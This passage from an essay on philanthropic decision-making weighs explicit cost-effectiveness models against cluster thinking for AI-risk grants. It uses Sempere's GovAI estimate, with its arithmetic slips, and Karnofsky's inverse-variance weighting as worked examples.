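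Sempere's own model of GovAI, the research centre behind the Oxford grant, has most of these problems. He gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He then guessed that the centre's work would raise the chance of things going well from 50% to 55%, mainly because Allan Dafoe of GovAI had taken a senior post at DeepMind. Sempere thought the true improvement could be less than a tenth as large.

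The arithmetic is unreliable too. Sempere reports a risk reduction of 8.1 basis points, but his inputs multiply to 16. When he replaces the single numbers with ranges, he reports 52 basis points, but the ranges he lists average about 6. He then uses 72 to work out what the centre is worth.

None of this affects his conclusion that GovAI is an outstanding opportunity. At the low end of Zhang's prices, $100 million per basis point, even 6 basis points are worth $600 million, more than a thousand times the cost of the Oxford grant. With a margin that large, a tenfold error can't change the decision. It depends on whether one believes the centre will improve the outcome at all, and Sempere's evidence for that was one person's job.

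### Reasons to think that models help

Readers can find the errors in Sempere's model only because he wrote down each step. The researcher who assigned 71% of the total value to the Oxford grant may have made worse mistakes, but there is no calculation to check. Sempere thought that both methods led to the same conclusion and that the explicit one was much easier to examine and challenge.

The best reply to the charge of motivated reasoning is that a model gives others a chance to notice when people are deceiving themselves, even though it doesn't stop them from doing so. A grantmaker who wants to fund a friend's project can rationalise it in prose as easily as in a spreadsheet, and probably more easily, because vague words such as "promising" don't commit anyone to a number.

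A model can also help people find the source of a disagreement. The Center for AI Safety commissioned its models of student and professional programmes to help it choose between the programmes, and found that their ranking depends on whether research is worth more now or later. Two people arguing about whether to fund a summer course or a workshop might never discover that they disagree about this. Once they do, they can discuss it directly instead of arguing about the details of each programme.

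The Center for AI Safety reports that the models have helped it evaluate its programmes, but doesn't name any programme that it expanded or closed because of them. It also lists the models' weaknesses, including that they omit effects such as how programmes interact and what staff learn by running programmes.

Grantmakers can also use models to rule out bad options, which requires much less accuracy than ranking good ones. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests asking whether an organisation is doing anything at all, whether it is absurdly inefficient, and whether some other project is better in every respect. A model that is wrong by a factor of ten is still accurate enough to rule out a proposal that is a thousand times too expensive.

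A scoring rubric, in which evaluators award points for different qualities, is a simpler way to make reasons explicit. It discourages grantmakers from deciding based on whatever they happen to like, and it can make their decisions more consistent, though not necessarily better. As the same paper points out, a project with twice as many points may not be twice as valuable, and a rubric can give too little weight to the quality that matters most.

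### One chain of reasoning or several perspectives

Much of the disagreement over models is about how much influence a single argument should have. Karnofsky distinguishes *sequence thinking*, which means making a best guess at each step of one argument and accepting the conclusion, from *cluster thinking*, which means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of the least certain ones.

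Suppose a donor is choosing between an AI grant and bed nets that would save 100 lives. The donor's explicit model estimates that the AI grant would save a million lives, but the record of similar projects and outside experts' opinions both suggest it would save none. A sequence thinker who trusts the model chooses the AI grant. A cluster thinker who gives each of the three perspectives one vote chooses the nets by two to one, and would do so even if the model's estimate were a billion lives.

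Karnofsky sees advantages in both sequence thinking and cluster thinking. Sequence thinking makes assumptions visible and lets people reach surprising conclusions, so he considers it very useful for generating and discussing ideas. But one bad guess can make the final result wrong, and a large enough number at any step will outweigh everything else. He thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions.

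He illustrates this with two bets that each pay $100. One depends on a fair coin, and the other on whether a little-known business goes public, which an investor guesses has a 50% chance. Both have an expected value of $50. But if only a third of the investor's past bets have paid off, there is good reason to doubt the guess about the business, though not the coin's odds. Karnofsky also notes that people can be confident in an action without a detailed model. Someone who can buy Apple shares at half the market price should do so, even if they have no idea what the shares will be worth next year.

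Karnofsky's formal version weights each model in proportion to one divided by the square of its uncertainty, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Suppose an explicit model values a grant at 1,000, with an uncertainty of 1,000, and two other perspectives value it at 5 and 15, each with an uncertainty of 10. The combined estimate is about 10, compared with 340 for a simple average.

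Like shrinkage toward a prior, this protects against extreme claims only if the uncertainty grows with the claim. A more basic objection is that Karnofsky supports cluster thinking partly by pointing out that successful forecasters combine many models, but combining predictions is not the same as limiting each model's influence on a decision. In the AI grant example, suppose the donor thinks there is a 1% chance that the explicit model is right and a 99% chance that the grant will save nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 10,000, a hundred times as many as the nets would save. A donor who still chooses the nets is not maximising expected value under those beliefs, and needs some other reason for the choice.

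Cluster thinking also tends to count against unusual ideas, since they conflict with expert opinion and have no record of success. This protects donors from many bad ideas, but it would have counted against work on AI risk when few experts took it seriously. The weights are usually informal, so a funder can adjust them to suit a favourite project, just as an analyst can adjust the inputs to a model.

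Open Philanthropy's ranking of its longtermist grants in 2022 was close to cluster thinking, since it combined rough estimates with the intuitions of several people. When a model is one perspective among several, it can change a grant decision only if the others are fairly evenly balanced, so even a useful model may seldom change one. A funder could measure how often this happens by asking staff to record a decision before they see the model's result and again afterwards. If the two decisions never differ over a few hundred grants, the models aren't guiding grantmaking.
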